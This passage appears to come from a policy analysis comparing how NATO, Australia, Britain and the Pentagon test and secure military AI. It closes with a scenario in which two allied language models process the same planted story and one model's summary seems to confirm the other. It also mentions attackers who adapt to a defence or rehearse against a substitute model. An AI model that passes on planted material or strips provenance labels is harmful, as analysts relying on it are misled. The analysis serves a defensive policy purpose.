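| NATO | Project owners assess themselves; a board accredits security | Shared facilities planned; Maven tested in exercises | None described in the strategy summary | Principles, strategy summary and announcements |
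| Australia | Not set out in the principles or the 2021 method | Called for in principle | Named in general cyber guidance | Principles and a voluntary method |

Britain's approach is the easiest for outsiders to examine, and it makes considering hostile interference compulsory. Neither JSP 936 nor NATO's summary describes an enemy who studies a defence and changes the attack in response. The Pentagon's security guide goes slightly further by listing attackers who practise on a substitute model. None of the three documents requires a test in which attackers keep adjusting until they succeed or run out of time.

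These differences matter when allies share intelligence. The allied unit near the crossing might use a language model to write its report, which the American model would then summarise as a separate source. If both models had processed the same planted story, the second would seem to confirm the first. JSP 936 requires a British unit to label any product made with AI, which would give the American analyst a reason to ask what the report was based on. But her own model would have to keep the label when it condensed the report into a sentence.
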